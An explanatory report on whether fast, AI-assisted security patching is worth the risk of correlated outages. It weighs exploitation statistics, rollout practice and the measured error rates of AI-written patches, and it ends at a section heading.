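# Fast AI-Driven Patching and the Risk of Correlated Outages

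## What is traded when a security fix is pushed faster?

*An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) defines a vulnerability in the usual way, as a weakness in a program's logic through which an adversary can damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. For example, it may let an outsider read data, alter it or take over the machine. A vulnerability that becomes public usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue of known flaws. Exploitation is an attacker's use of a vulnerability against a real system. A patch, or fix, is a change to software or its configuration that removes the vulnerability. A mitigation, such as a firewall rule that keeps strangers away from the machine, blocks or limits attacks but leaves the vulnerability in place.

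Within organisations, security staff have argued for decades for installing fixes at once, while the people who need the machines for their work have argued for testing first. The US standards agency's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022) describes the trade-off. Quick deployment gives attackers less time but raises the risk that an untested change will disrupt operations. Testing lowers that risk but gives attackers more time, and it can still miss problems. AI has increased both risks, because models now find vulnerabilities, write fixes for them and turn published fixes into attacks.

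### One flaw, from discovery to restart

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source library that web servers use to encrypt connections. She reports it privately to the library's maintainers, who may be a handful of volunteers. By industry convention, she keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The maintainers confirm the flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else. They then release a new version with an advisory that names the affected versions and briefly describes the problem, normally without instructions for attacking it (Murphy and Stone, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025).

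The maintainers control everything until the release, when control passes to whoever runs the software, and sometimes to a company in between. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had a simple fix, and people who ran affected web servers could install it quickly. But makers of firewalls and industrial control systems had built web servers that used OpenSSL into their products. Their customers had to wait while each maker took the new version, rebuilt its software, tested it and shipped an update. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that it never happened where the maker had gone out of business.

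Staff at the organisation that runs the machines have to find out which ones use the library, check that the patch is genuine, test it, choose a time, distribute it and install it. They then have to restart the machines, because a running program usually keeps using the old code in memory, which can leave a machine vulnerable even with the patch on its disk. Souppaya and Scarfone also include checking that the patch has taken effect and monitoring it afterwards, because a user may uninstall it or restore an old version from a backup.

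Who makes these decisions depends on the kind of software.

| Decision | Browser that updates itself | Cloud service | Server the organisation runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and test the fix | Vendor | Provider | Vendor or open-source maintainers |
| Start the rollout | Vendor | Provider | Organisation |
| Restart the software | User | Provider | Organisation, often in a planned outage window |
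| Stop a bad rollout | Vendor | Provider | Organisation |

Real organisations are less tidy than the table. Kholoosi and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of people who do this work and found that uncertainty about who is responsible was one of the most persistent complaints. Customers can also take back some of the vendor's control. In *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a record of a government meeting on software supply chains, one participant described holding back vendors' updates for a day to several weeks, so that the vendor has time to fix a bad release before the customer installs it. This works only if other customers install the update first. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide for vendors from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the FBI and Australia's cyber agency, criticises the practice of staying a version behind, since the skipped version may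 contain a security fix. It recommends that vendors deploy so reliably that customers no longer want to wait.

### Three speeds

"Faster patching" can mean three different things.

Writing time is the time from the report of a flaw to a working fix. It averaged two weeks for serious flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in early 2026.

The start delay is the time from when a fix exists to when the first affected machine receives it. Mozilla puts fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships the browser version that contains them. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 19 days for 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine.

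Rollout length is the time between patching the first machine and the last. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11. Most patching policies set a remediation time, which covers the start delay and the rollout but not the time taken to write the patch.

An AI system that writes patches shortens only the writing time. Murphy and Stone argued in 2025 that this would do little for most organisations, because waiting for a fix was rarely what exposed them. They cited a report from Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team, that vendors had met its disclosure deadline for 96.9% of the issues it found. A year later, open-source maintainers were telling Anthropic that they could not keep up with reports of flaws, and some asked it to slow its own reports down. Both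 accounts can be right, because faster patch writing helps volunteers who have more reports than they can handle a good deal, but does nothing for a company that leaves fixes uninstalled for months.

Public disclosure of the flaw is another separate event. In *X.js* (2026), a collection of flaws in packages for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript on servers, the median gap between a patch and its advisory was 162 days up to 2018, 64 days for 2021, and between one and five days since 2023. Users and attackers now learn of a fix almost as soon as it exists. A fix in public source code can reveal the flaw even earlier, before users know there is anything to install. For this reason, *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI involvement in security advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, treats publication, patching and review as distinct events instead of combining them into one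 measure of speed.

The effect of patching faster depends on whether an operator starts sooner or rolls out the update more quickly. Suppose two operators have 1,000 machines each. One waits a week and then updates everything within an hour. The other starts at once and spreads the update evenly over the same week. Both finish on day seven and can report the same remediation time, but the first operator's machines are all vulnerable for seven days, and the second's for three and a half on average. If the fix is bad and staff take a day to notice and stop the rollout, the first operator loses all 1,000 machines and the second about 143. The first operator's only advantage is that other organisations may find the fault during the week of waiting.

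### Two harms

The first harm is a breach that happens because a fix came late. On March 6, 2017, the Apache project announced a serious flaw in Struts, a tool for building web applications. The credit agency Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on May 13 and stole records on about 148 million Americans, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Faster patching of the systems Equifax knew about would not have prevented the breach, because the rollout was incomplete.

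The second harm is an outage caused by a bad fix. A patch can break the program it repairs or disturb other software on the same machine. It can also fail to close the flaw or, as Souppaya and Scarfone warn, quietly change a security setting and create a new vulnerability. The patch defect rate is the share of fixes that break something or fail to close the flaw. The best-known bad update is probably the one from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) cited it when publishing the joint guidance on safe deployment.

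Souppaya and Scarfone think that organisations fear outages from patching too much. Managers see such an outage as damage they did to themselves and a breach as damage somebody else did to them, so they put off the patch. Yet an organisation can largely control the disruption from patching, and it has little control over an attack. This argument is good when an organisation patches its own server on a quiet evening with staff standing by. It is much weaker when the vendor chooses the time and updates every customer at once, because the customer then controls neither the outage nor the attack.

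Unlike ordinary breakdowns, a bad update can make every machine fail at once from a single shared cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If each of 1,000 machines has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail and the other 990 can carry the work. If all 1,000 take the same daily update, and each update has a 1% chance of being fatal, then all of them will fail on about one day in a hundred and none will fail on the rest.

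The average number of failures is the same in both cases, ten a day. A spare machine covers for an independent failure but doesn't help if it took the same update. People outside see a correlated outage, with many machines or organisations down at once.

Delaying a fix can also lead to correlated damage. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released two months earlier, and it cost more than $4 billion. The damage is correlated because one exploit works on every machine with the same flaw, much as a bad patch breaks every machine that installs it.

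The standard compromise is staged deployment, in which the operator or vendor releases a change to successively larger groups of machines and checks for trouble between groups. The machines in the first small group are called canaries, and the soak time is how long staff watch one stage before starting the next. If something goes wrong, they halt the rollout and return the affected machines to the previous version, which is called a rollback. CISA wants vendors to try new versions on their own staff, then on a few customers, then on more, with a way to stop the rollout in an emergency. It tells vendors to consider how fast to release an urgent security fix but does not specify a speed. Even in an emergency, Souppaya and Scarfone would send a patch to a few canaries for somewhere between a few minutes and a few hours, then to the remaining machines over the following hours or days.

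### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI models now find software flaws in bulk. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge they had patched 629. The gap overstates the backlog a little, because 3,225 of those reports went out without an independent check and may include false alarms. However, the 629 figure counts patches that maintainers have released, whether or not anybody has installed them. These flaws are part of a wider surge. The research group Epoch AI found that serious CVEs from 21 large organisations passed three and a half times the old monthly record in June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in May to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

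Attackers can compare the software before and after a fix to work out what the fix repaired. This used to take scarce experts days or weeks. When Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview the public code of their 18 Firefox fixes, it wrote working exploits for eight of them, the first in under an hour. They conclude that monthly releases and staged rollouts over several weeks are no longer adequate.

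That conclusion goes further than the experiment. The model attacked only the JavaScript engine, not the full browser, and a real campaign also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection, as the researchers acknowledge. They also don't count the outages that slow rollouts prevent. Still, shortening one of an attacker's slowest steps from weeks to hours is a big change, and any case for a long soak time now has to account for it.

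Two theoretical papers examine whether defenders can keep pace with attackers by speeding up too. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) questions the old assumption that finding more flaws makes everyone safer. Actionable findings pile up if they arrive faster than an organisation can validate, test, deploy and verify the fixes. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a population of attackers that grows around each flaw until defenders discover and patch it. The expected number of exploits stays finite only while the attackers' growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. Even if both sides speed up by the same proportion, the defenders' bottleneck can move, and the expected number of exploits can then grow without limit. The paper's main measure of risk counts exploits before the patch arrives, so it doesn't capture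 the harm from a patch that takes down the whole fleet.

### A question that evidence can answer

Whether to patch faster depends on the particular fix and the group of machines receiving it. Finishing a rollout a day sooner is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it adds.

Let *a* be the number of breaches to expect during the extra day of exposure, and *B* the harm of each. Let *q* be the chance that the fix is bad, *m* the number of extra machines that a bad fix reaches before someone halts the rollout, and *C* the harm of each machine going down. Finishing a day sooner is worth it when

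*a* × *B* > *q* × *m* × *C*

*C*, the harm per machine, rises as more machines go down together. One dead computer is an annoyance for a hospital, but losing all of them forces it to turn patients away. *B* behaves similarly when a password stolen from one machine opens the others.

When nobody attacks a flaw, *a* is close to zero and waiting a few days does almost no harm. Under mass attack, *a* can be large enough to justify rushing out even a rather shaky fix. Most fixes fall between these cases, and whether to rush them depends on facts that people can measure. Two of these are how soon attacks begin after a fix becomes public and what share of unpatched machines they reach. It also matters how often fixes are bad, especially hurried or AI-written ones, how long it takes to notice and stop a bad one, and whether a small canary group shows the fault at all. The last factors are how many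 machines share the update and how hard they are to restore. A mitigation that holds off attackers for a day or two strengthens the case for waiting, because it lowers *a* and gives staff time to test the patch.

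## How much exploitation does a faster fix prevent?

Installing a fix a day sooner prevents a breach only if an attacker would have reached the machine on that day. The number of such breaches, *a* in the formula above, is hard to estimate, and the statistics people usually quote for it measure something else.

### How soon attacks begin

The best-known statistic is time-to-exploit, the gap between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimated a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that the first known attack came a week before the patch on average. The mean was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

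These averages come from Google's threat intelligence group, which studies vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The 2024 figure of minus one day covers 112 of them, according to *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), a report by Qualys, which sells patching software. A mean over so few cases can mislead. Suppose attackers first use nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, yet every operator had five days to fix nine of the ten flaws. Cases as extreme as the tenth do occur. Qualys lists a Windows flaw that attackers were using 182 days before its disclosure.

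In two recent datasets, just under a third of intrusions or breaches began with a vulnerability. Mandiant (2026) found that 32% of intrusions began with an exploit, based on more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with a vulnerability and 13% with stolen credentials, leaving out breaches caused by staff errors and misuse. Its data cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between October 2024 and November 2025, pooled from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms.

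Mandiant's clients have usually suffered a serious incident, while Verizon's sample is much broader, so it is reassuring that the two figures nearly match. Even perfect patching would have prevented the initial entry in at most about a third of these breaches, and in fewer than that because some of the exploited flaws had no patch.

Rapid7, another security company, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the KEV list. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in a year. This measure overstates the time to exploitation because it includes however long CISA takes to confirm an attack, but it moved in the same direction as Google's.

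### Few flaws are ever attacked

These time measures cover only flaws that somebody attacked. Of the 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, Qualys confirmed that attackers had weaponised 357, or 0.74%. In February 2026, the KEV list held 1,517 of the 315,354 vulnerabilities ever catalogued, or 0.48%. At the Qualys rate, an operator who installed 1,000 randomly chosen patches a week sooner would have fixed about seven weaponised flaws sooner.

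The true share of flaws that attackers exploit is certainly higher. Qualys counted only remotely exploitable flaws that attackers were actively using and that had working demonstration code. Its count also misses undetected attacks, and attackers had little time to exploit flaws disclosed late in the year. But even if the true share were five times larger, more than 96% of flaws would go unattacked.

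AI may raise the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of attacks, and they cite a 2017 estimate that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. If a model can do the job in an hour, attackers can use flaws that were not worth three weeks of an expert's time. The number of weaponised flaws was already rising, from 131 of those disclosed in 2022 to 357 of those disclosed in 2025, mostly because disclosures nearly doubled.

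The 2025 data show little sign of an AI effect. For its report, Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups that Anthropic had acted against for misusing Claude. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) says they mostly sought help with techniques that defenders already knew. Kutscher also declined to call 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. But these data mostly predate the models that turned Firefox patches into exploits, and Verizon points to faster AI-assisted work in early 2026, so the 0.74% is better read as a low estimate for today's flaws.

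### When the attack comes before the fix

Faster installation cannot protect a victim who is attacked before a fix exists. Munera reports Verizon's finding that attackers had used 29% of the 2025 KEV flaws before public disclosure. Qualys found a higher share, 26 of 52, among flaws for which it had a complete record of the attacks. Qualys acknowledges that this group probably overrepresents famous cases, so 29% is the better guide.

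The patch may not end the breach for those early victims, because it closes the flaw without removing an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network devices. It has gone undetected for nearly 400 days and routinely survives reboots and standard clean-up.

Faster patching can still protect later victims, and there are usually many of them. In 2025, at least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint Server through a pair of flaws known as ToolShell before Microsoft had fixed them. Help Net Security reports that three more groups began exploiting the flaws after the patches shipped. Anyone who installed the patches promptly was protected against those three.

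Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, followed the same course over a longer period. Hackers linked to China used it against Tibetan organisations weeks before disclosure. Once it was public, Russian military intelligence used it against more than 500 Ukrainian targets, and ransomware gangs adopted it in the months that followed. Qualys calculated the average affected organisation's exposure in machine-days, where one machine-day is one machine left vulnerable for one day. About 36% of the exposure came before disclosure, 19% in the next 23 days, and 44% after that. Nearly two-thirds of the exposure therefore came after disclosure, even though attackers had the flaw for a month before anyone else knew about it.

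For the same reason, another Qualys figure is less alarming than it looks. Qualys calculates that organisations fixed 88% of the 52 flaws it studied more slowly than attackers exploited them. It compares the date of the first attack on anyone, anywhere, with the date by which the average organisation had patched. If spies break into one ministry on day 2 and a hospital patches on day 20, the hospital counts as slower than the attackers, even if nobody ever tried to attack it.

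### How a published fix reveals the flaw

The lines that a patch changes often reveal the mistake it fixes. If the new version checks a message's length before storing it, the old one presumably did not. An attacker then has to find a way to get a harmful message to that part of the program, and can test each attempt against the old version until one works. This work consists of reading unfamiliar code and retrying after each failure, and language models are good at both.

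In 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand downloaded the source code changes from several security patches to React, a widely used framework for building websites. With a language model's help, he built a working exploit in 30 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The result is consistent with the Firefox experiment described earlier and has the same limit, because Anand did not have to find victims or avoid getting caught.

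Anand has more than ten years of experience in the field, and React's source code is public, which makes the changes easy to read. Still, operators of open-source software would now be unwise to count on any of the few days they used to have while attackers studied a patch.

Keeping a flaw quiet until everyone is ready is also unsafe, because other people may find it. When Anand reported a bug that let customers of an online store pay nothing, the vendor told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher agreed to a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux systems so that they could prepare patches for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Other people found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any Linux distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Even the fastest operators had nothing to install and could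 only try to block the attack by other means.

### The expected loss for one machine

These pieces fit into a simple model. The expected breach loss for a machine that stays unpatched until time *t* is

*p* × *R*(*t*) × *B*

Here *p* is the chance that attackers use the flaw at all, *R*(*t*) is the chance that they reach this machine by time *t* if they do, and *B* is the cost of the breach. The benefit of patching a day sooner is *p* × *B* times the increase in *R* over that day. Adding up *p* times that increase over all machines gives *a* in the earlier formula.

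The table applies the model to a week's delay on two machines. The daily chances and the costs are invented. The 0.74% is Qualys' figure for the share of flaws that attackers weaponised, and *p* is 1 for a flaw that attackers are known to be using.

| | Internet-facing server | Internal workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being reached per day, once attackers use the flaw | 3% | 0.02% |
| Chance of being reached within a week | 19% | 0.14% |
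| Cost of a breach | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss from the week, flaw under attack (*p* = 1) | $192,000 | $70 |
| Expected loss from the week, typical flaw (*p* = 0.0074) | $1,400 | $0.52 |

Suppose a fix has a 1% chance of disabling a workstation, at a cost of $500. The expected damage is $5, and waiting a week saves at most that, because waiting helps only if other people find the fault in the meantime. For the typical flaw, $5 is ten times the expected breach loss, so the workstation can wait. If attackers are using the flaw, the expected breach loss is $70, so it's worth patching the workstation quickly. The server is worth patching quickly in both cases unless an outage there costs more than $140,000. These estimates treat each machine separately, so they understate the harm when a bad fix takes down every workstation at once.

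The value of *p* can jump overnight. If somebody reports an attack, a patch that could reasonably wait becomes urgent. An operator therefore gains a lot from noticing the change quickly, perhaps more than from installing every patch equally fast.

Calling a workstation "internal" can also be misleading. An attacker could exploit Follina by emailing an office worker a specially made Word document. For flaws in browsers and document readers, the workstation's daily chance of exploitation should be much closer to the server's. A worm, which spreads from machine to machine by itself, also raises the chance for the whole building at once.

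The daily chance also changes over time. watchTowr's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) describes a Verizon study of 1.4 million observations of about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years. The probability that attackers would use a flaw again fell by roughly half 30 days after the last observed attack, halved again at 90 days, and halved once more at about nine months. After a year without attacks, the flaw was about as likely to be exploited as one that nobody had ever attacked. A new attack restarts the count, so old flaws that attackers use steadily do not become safe.

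### How long installation really takes

Organisations fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon. The median time to full resolution rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, CyberScoop reports. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) reports from the same data that the share of these vulnerabilities left untouched rose from 12% to 16%. Because attackers were known to be using all of these flaws, *p* is 1 and delay does the most harm.

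Qualys, which supplied the underlying records (more than a billion over four years), gives a more favourable picture in its own report. Among flaws that organisations eventually fixed, the median time from detection to fix was nine days, the same as the year before. By the end of the period, organisations had closed 91% of all instances, counting each flaw on each machine as one instance.

Both accounts can be true. An organisation that patches 990 of its 1,000 machines has fixed 99% of its instances of a flaw but has not fully remediated it. Equifax was in a similar position in 2017, when attackers got in through one application it had missed. Qualys' nine-day figure also excludes machines that have not been fixed yet. Verizon's measure is better for judging whether an attacker can still get in somewhere, while Qualys' is better for judging how much of the fleet is exposed.

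Teams fixed a smaller share of instances linked to the KEV list because the total grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million, not because staff worked more slowly. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that defenders fixed 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before, yet these early fixes fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total.

Verizon found that organisations at their best fix 30% to 40% of instances in the first week after detection. That limit has barely moved in four years, but it seems to come from approvals and maintenance windows, which organisations can change. Verizon's suggestion, in a passage that runZero quotes, that it may be a "speed of light" for remediation seems too strong. Qualys' figures mix machines that update automatically with machines that somebody has to take out of service by hand. The median time to fix was consistently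 under 14 days for office computers and the software on them, but 232 days for a Cisco network operating system.

### The slow tail or the first hours?

Far more exposure builds up later, on the machines that operators patch last, than in the first hours, which are the focus of most argument about fast patching. Qualys measures this with survival analysis, which follows every instance from the start and counts how many are still open at each date, including those nobody ever fixes. About 86% of instances are open when CISA lists a flaw. The second column below gives Qualys' figures for later dates, using the latest year of data. The third comes from joining those points with straight lines and adding up the time that instances stayed open.

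| Days after CISA lists the flaw | Instances still open at the end | Share of the year's exposure | Same, if attackers lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 68.1% | 8% | 16% |
| 7 to 28 | 35.0% | 16% | 33% |
| 28 to 91 | 20.6% | 25% | 27% |
| 91 to 182 | 13.4% | 22% | 12% |
| 182 to 364 | 9.0% | 29% | 12% |

About three-quarters of the exposure comes after day 28, and only a little over 1% in the first 24 hours. But a day of exposure in month six is probably less dangerous than a day in week one. The last column adjusts for this using the pattern Verizon found. It assumes that attackers stop as soon as CISA lists the flaw, so the danger halves after about a month, again after three months and again after nine. Even then, half of the risk comes after day 28. This assumption understates the later risk, because attackers often continue for much longer.

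Patching in the first day would prevent as much exploitation as eliminating the whole tail only if attackers reached machines about 20 times as fast on that day as during the rest of the month. That could happen to internet-facing servers when attackers scan the whole internet with a ready-made exploit. It seems unlikely for a typical fleet, because strangers cannot reach most of its machines directly. Time-to-exploit cannot settle the question, because it measures when the first attack happened, not how many machines attackers reached on each day after it.

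Qualys found that the slowest fixes were on network equipment, application servers and backup systems, where the median fix often took months. An intruder who takes over one of these can do far more than one who takes over a laptop. The tail of slow fixes surely includes some forgotten laptops too, which matter less.

Attackers first used one flaw in Oracle's WebLogic, a platform for running business applications, 71 days after its disclosure. The average organisation took 242 days to fix it, but an operator who patched within two months would have been ahead of every known attack. Patching in seven hours instead of seven days would have given no further protection against those attacks.

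Patching the slowest systems sooner also carries less risk of an outage than patching within hours. By day 28 other customers have run the patch for weeks, and the vendor has probably withdrawn or repaired it if it was badly broken. An operator who finishes on day 30 instead of day 200 still benefits from nearly all of that testing, while one who finishes in six hours gets almost none of it. The exceptions are servers that stay unpatched for months because their owners know that updates tend to break them. Other customers' experience won't help much with an unusual old system.

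An operator who already patches everything within two weeks has no machines that stay unpatched for long. The remaining gain is in the first days, mostly on the few machines exposed to the internet.

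## How fast can AI produce a fix, and how often is the fix wrong?

Operators who install a fix within hours get almost no benefit from other customers' testing, so whether their machines keep working depends mostly on how well the fix was written and checked. The chance that a fix is bad is *q* in the earlier formula. Language models now do much of the writing. By July 2026 they were drafting fixes for most of the vulnerabilities found in Chrome, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

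### How an AI system repairs a flaw

Most AI repair systems start by reproducing the flaw. They need an input that triggers it, such as a malformed image that crashes a viewer, to show that the flaw is real and to test a fix. Another program has often found one already. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, for example, feeds open-source programs huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes, a technique called fuzzing. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes how OSS-Fuzz now passes memory errors in C and C++ programs to CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind.

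Next the system looks for the cause. A crash report shows where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake. If one function releases a block of memory too early, the crash comes later, in whichever function next uses that block. According to Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier*, CodeMender traces the problem back with more fuzzing and with theorem provers, which check logical claims about code. The repair may also need changes in more than one place. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that this was true for 54% of the flaws in one large collection of past C and C++ fixes and 60% in another.

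The system then proposes one or more changes. For Chrome, a fixing agent drafts several candidates and a critic agent picks the best. The two go back and forth as a programmer and a reviewer would. Other agents write new tests for the fix.

To check the patch, the system builds the patched program, repeats the attack and runs the project's existing tests. A failed attack alone is weak evidence that the patch works, because the attack would also fail if the program no longer started. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) therefore also remove the patch and require the attack to succeed again. If it still fails, something other than the patch was stopping it.

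A person usually reviews the patch before the maintainers merge it into the official code. In October 2025, human researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch before Google DeepMind (2025) submitted it to a project. Google engineers still did so in July 2026, although Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure. According to Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), the company is building tools that write and test Windows fixes from end to end, but people still take part in code review.

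### Minutes to write, days or weeks to release

An AI model's attempt at a patch costs a few dollars. In August 2026, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password paid an average of $2.11 per attempt with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 2026). These prices include automated checks but not the work of confirming that a patch is right.

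Google said in July 2026 that it takes one to two days to triage, fix and test a Chrome flaw and release the patch. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. That pace was faster than the two-week average for serious open-source flaws. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing their own code, while the open-source fixes had to go through volunteers.

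Older results show slower patching. CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, The Hacker News (2025) reported. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs containing 63 planted flaws. The systems found 54 and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

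DARPA's $152 figure is the cost of any successful task, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. People often quote it as the price of a patch, but the task could also be demonstrating a flaw or judging a bug report.

### Why faster writing may not bring faster patches

Sistany argued in September 2026 that writing the patch is usually not what delays a repair. The vendor still has to work out what else the change might affect and how likely it is to break something. It may also have to backport the fix, adapting it to older versions that customers still run, where the surrounding code can be quite different. It then has to schedule a release, and customers have to upgrade. Sistany holds that none of these steps is a code-generation problem, so making code easier to generate cannot remove the delay.

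Sistany acknowledges that the claim is argued rather than measured, because Sistany knows of no published breakdown of repair costs. The claim would be wrong if writing patches turned out to account for most of those costs. The Verizon figures Sistany cites on slow remediation cover operators installing published fixes, not vendors producing them. Sistany also makes an exception for flaws in a program's basic design, where the change itself is hard to devise. AI is furthest from solving those, and if it clears the easy flaws first, hard ones will make up a growing share of the remaining queue.

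A fix that enters Chrome's public code typically takes weeks to reach the version most people run. To shorten that gap, Google copies serious fixes straight into the current release, is moving to weekly security updates and is piloting two a week. Even then, a fix takes effect only after the user restarts the browser.

But Chrome also shows that AI can shorten some of the steps Sistany lists. Google says its agents save up to weeks of developer time by writing the tests that show whether a fix breaks anything. Regression tests check that old features still work, and Microsoft uses AI to choose the ones a change is most likely to affect. Backporting also looks well suited to language models, and Sistany names it as a promising topic for research. Release dates and customers' upgrade schedules are harder to automate.

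In open-source software, the delay comes from the human steps in patching, and it is growing. As of May 22, 2026, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to a record made at the time by Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. By November 2, the patched share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a fix had tripled to about 4,460. Some of this backlog is ordinary lag, because many reports were recent.

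Flaws also wait before they reach that queue. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the flaws that Claude found, but Anthropic had forwarded only 1,862 of them. Anthropic calls human checking the slowest step.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

A plausible patch passes the available tests, usually the original attack and the project's existing test suite. A correct patch also stops every other attack on the same flaw and leaves the rest of the program working as before. A machine can run the tests in minutes, but no practical test covers every attack and every legitimate use. Sistany notes reports of recent research systems producing plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain only flaws that people have already located and can reproduce, which are the easiest to fix.

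Human programmers also write plausible but wrong patches. In 2016 the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, learned that a malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. Their fix rejected any file whose full path didn't begin with the path of that folder. This stopped the reported attack, but if the chosen folder was /tmp/x/target, the check still let an archive write to /tmp/x/target_EVIL, because that path begins with the same characters. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the folder's name. The example comes from *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026), which describes a system built to catch such mistakes before release.

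### How often plausible AI patches are wrong

The most careful recent count is in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of Team Atlanta, the group that won DARPA's challenge. They tested ten combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026, on the 63 crashes from the final, giving each combination three attempts per crash. The patched program had to compile, pass the project's tests and no longer crash on the original input. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand.

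About 20% of the patches that passed every automated check were wrong with the best combination, and about 40% with the worst. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws. An early-2025 model in the same test fixed 33, and 38% of its passing patches were wrong. So the models were improving quickly, and stronger ones have come out since. The researchers ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

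They sorted the 145 wrong patches by what was wrong with them. Some patches count under more than one heading.

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | Added a safety check that also skipped later steps |
| Stopped the crash but left its cause | 38 | Enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the miscounted length |
| Added too weak a check | 28 | Limited a memory request, but set the limit far too high |
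| Relied on the wrong function or type | 15 | Sized a memory operation by a length that the attacker supplies |
| Chose the wrong kind of defence | 15 | Allowed some remote lookups when the fix was to disable them all |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | Reasonable but imperfect patch |

Many of these faults would not cause an outage. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the DARPA final, describes a patch that stopped a crash in colour-conversion code but got the colours wrong at the edges. An expert reviewer would rightly reject it, but it would not shut down a hospital. The 20% to 40% range is therefore an upper limit on the share of unreviewed AI patches that would do serious harm in a fast rollout, and the true share is probably much lower. The range is more worrying for security, because operators usually stop paying attention to a flaw once they install a patch, even if the patch only hides it.

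A wrong patch can also create a new flaw. In one case an agent removed a line that released memory, so the program's memory use kept growing.

*SoK* also examined the competing systems. Team Atlanta's system got 84% of its patches right, and the system from Trail of Bits, the runner-up, got 79%. Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's systems got only 32% and 23% right, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two flaws. Shellphish's system got every patch right, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, though its score also reflects which flaws it happened to patch.

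Iranmanesh and colleagues tested patches more aggressively. They took 101 published flaws in C, C++ and Java programs and had one AI agent write a patch that stopped a working attack. A second agent then attacked the patched program, and in 41 of the 101 runs it found another attack that worked. Some of these were probably variations on the first attack, so the true figure may be lower. The study used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model. A stronger model would probably write better patches, but it might also find more ways around them.

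### Where the claim that half of AI patches fail comes from

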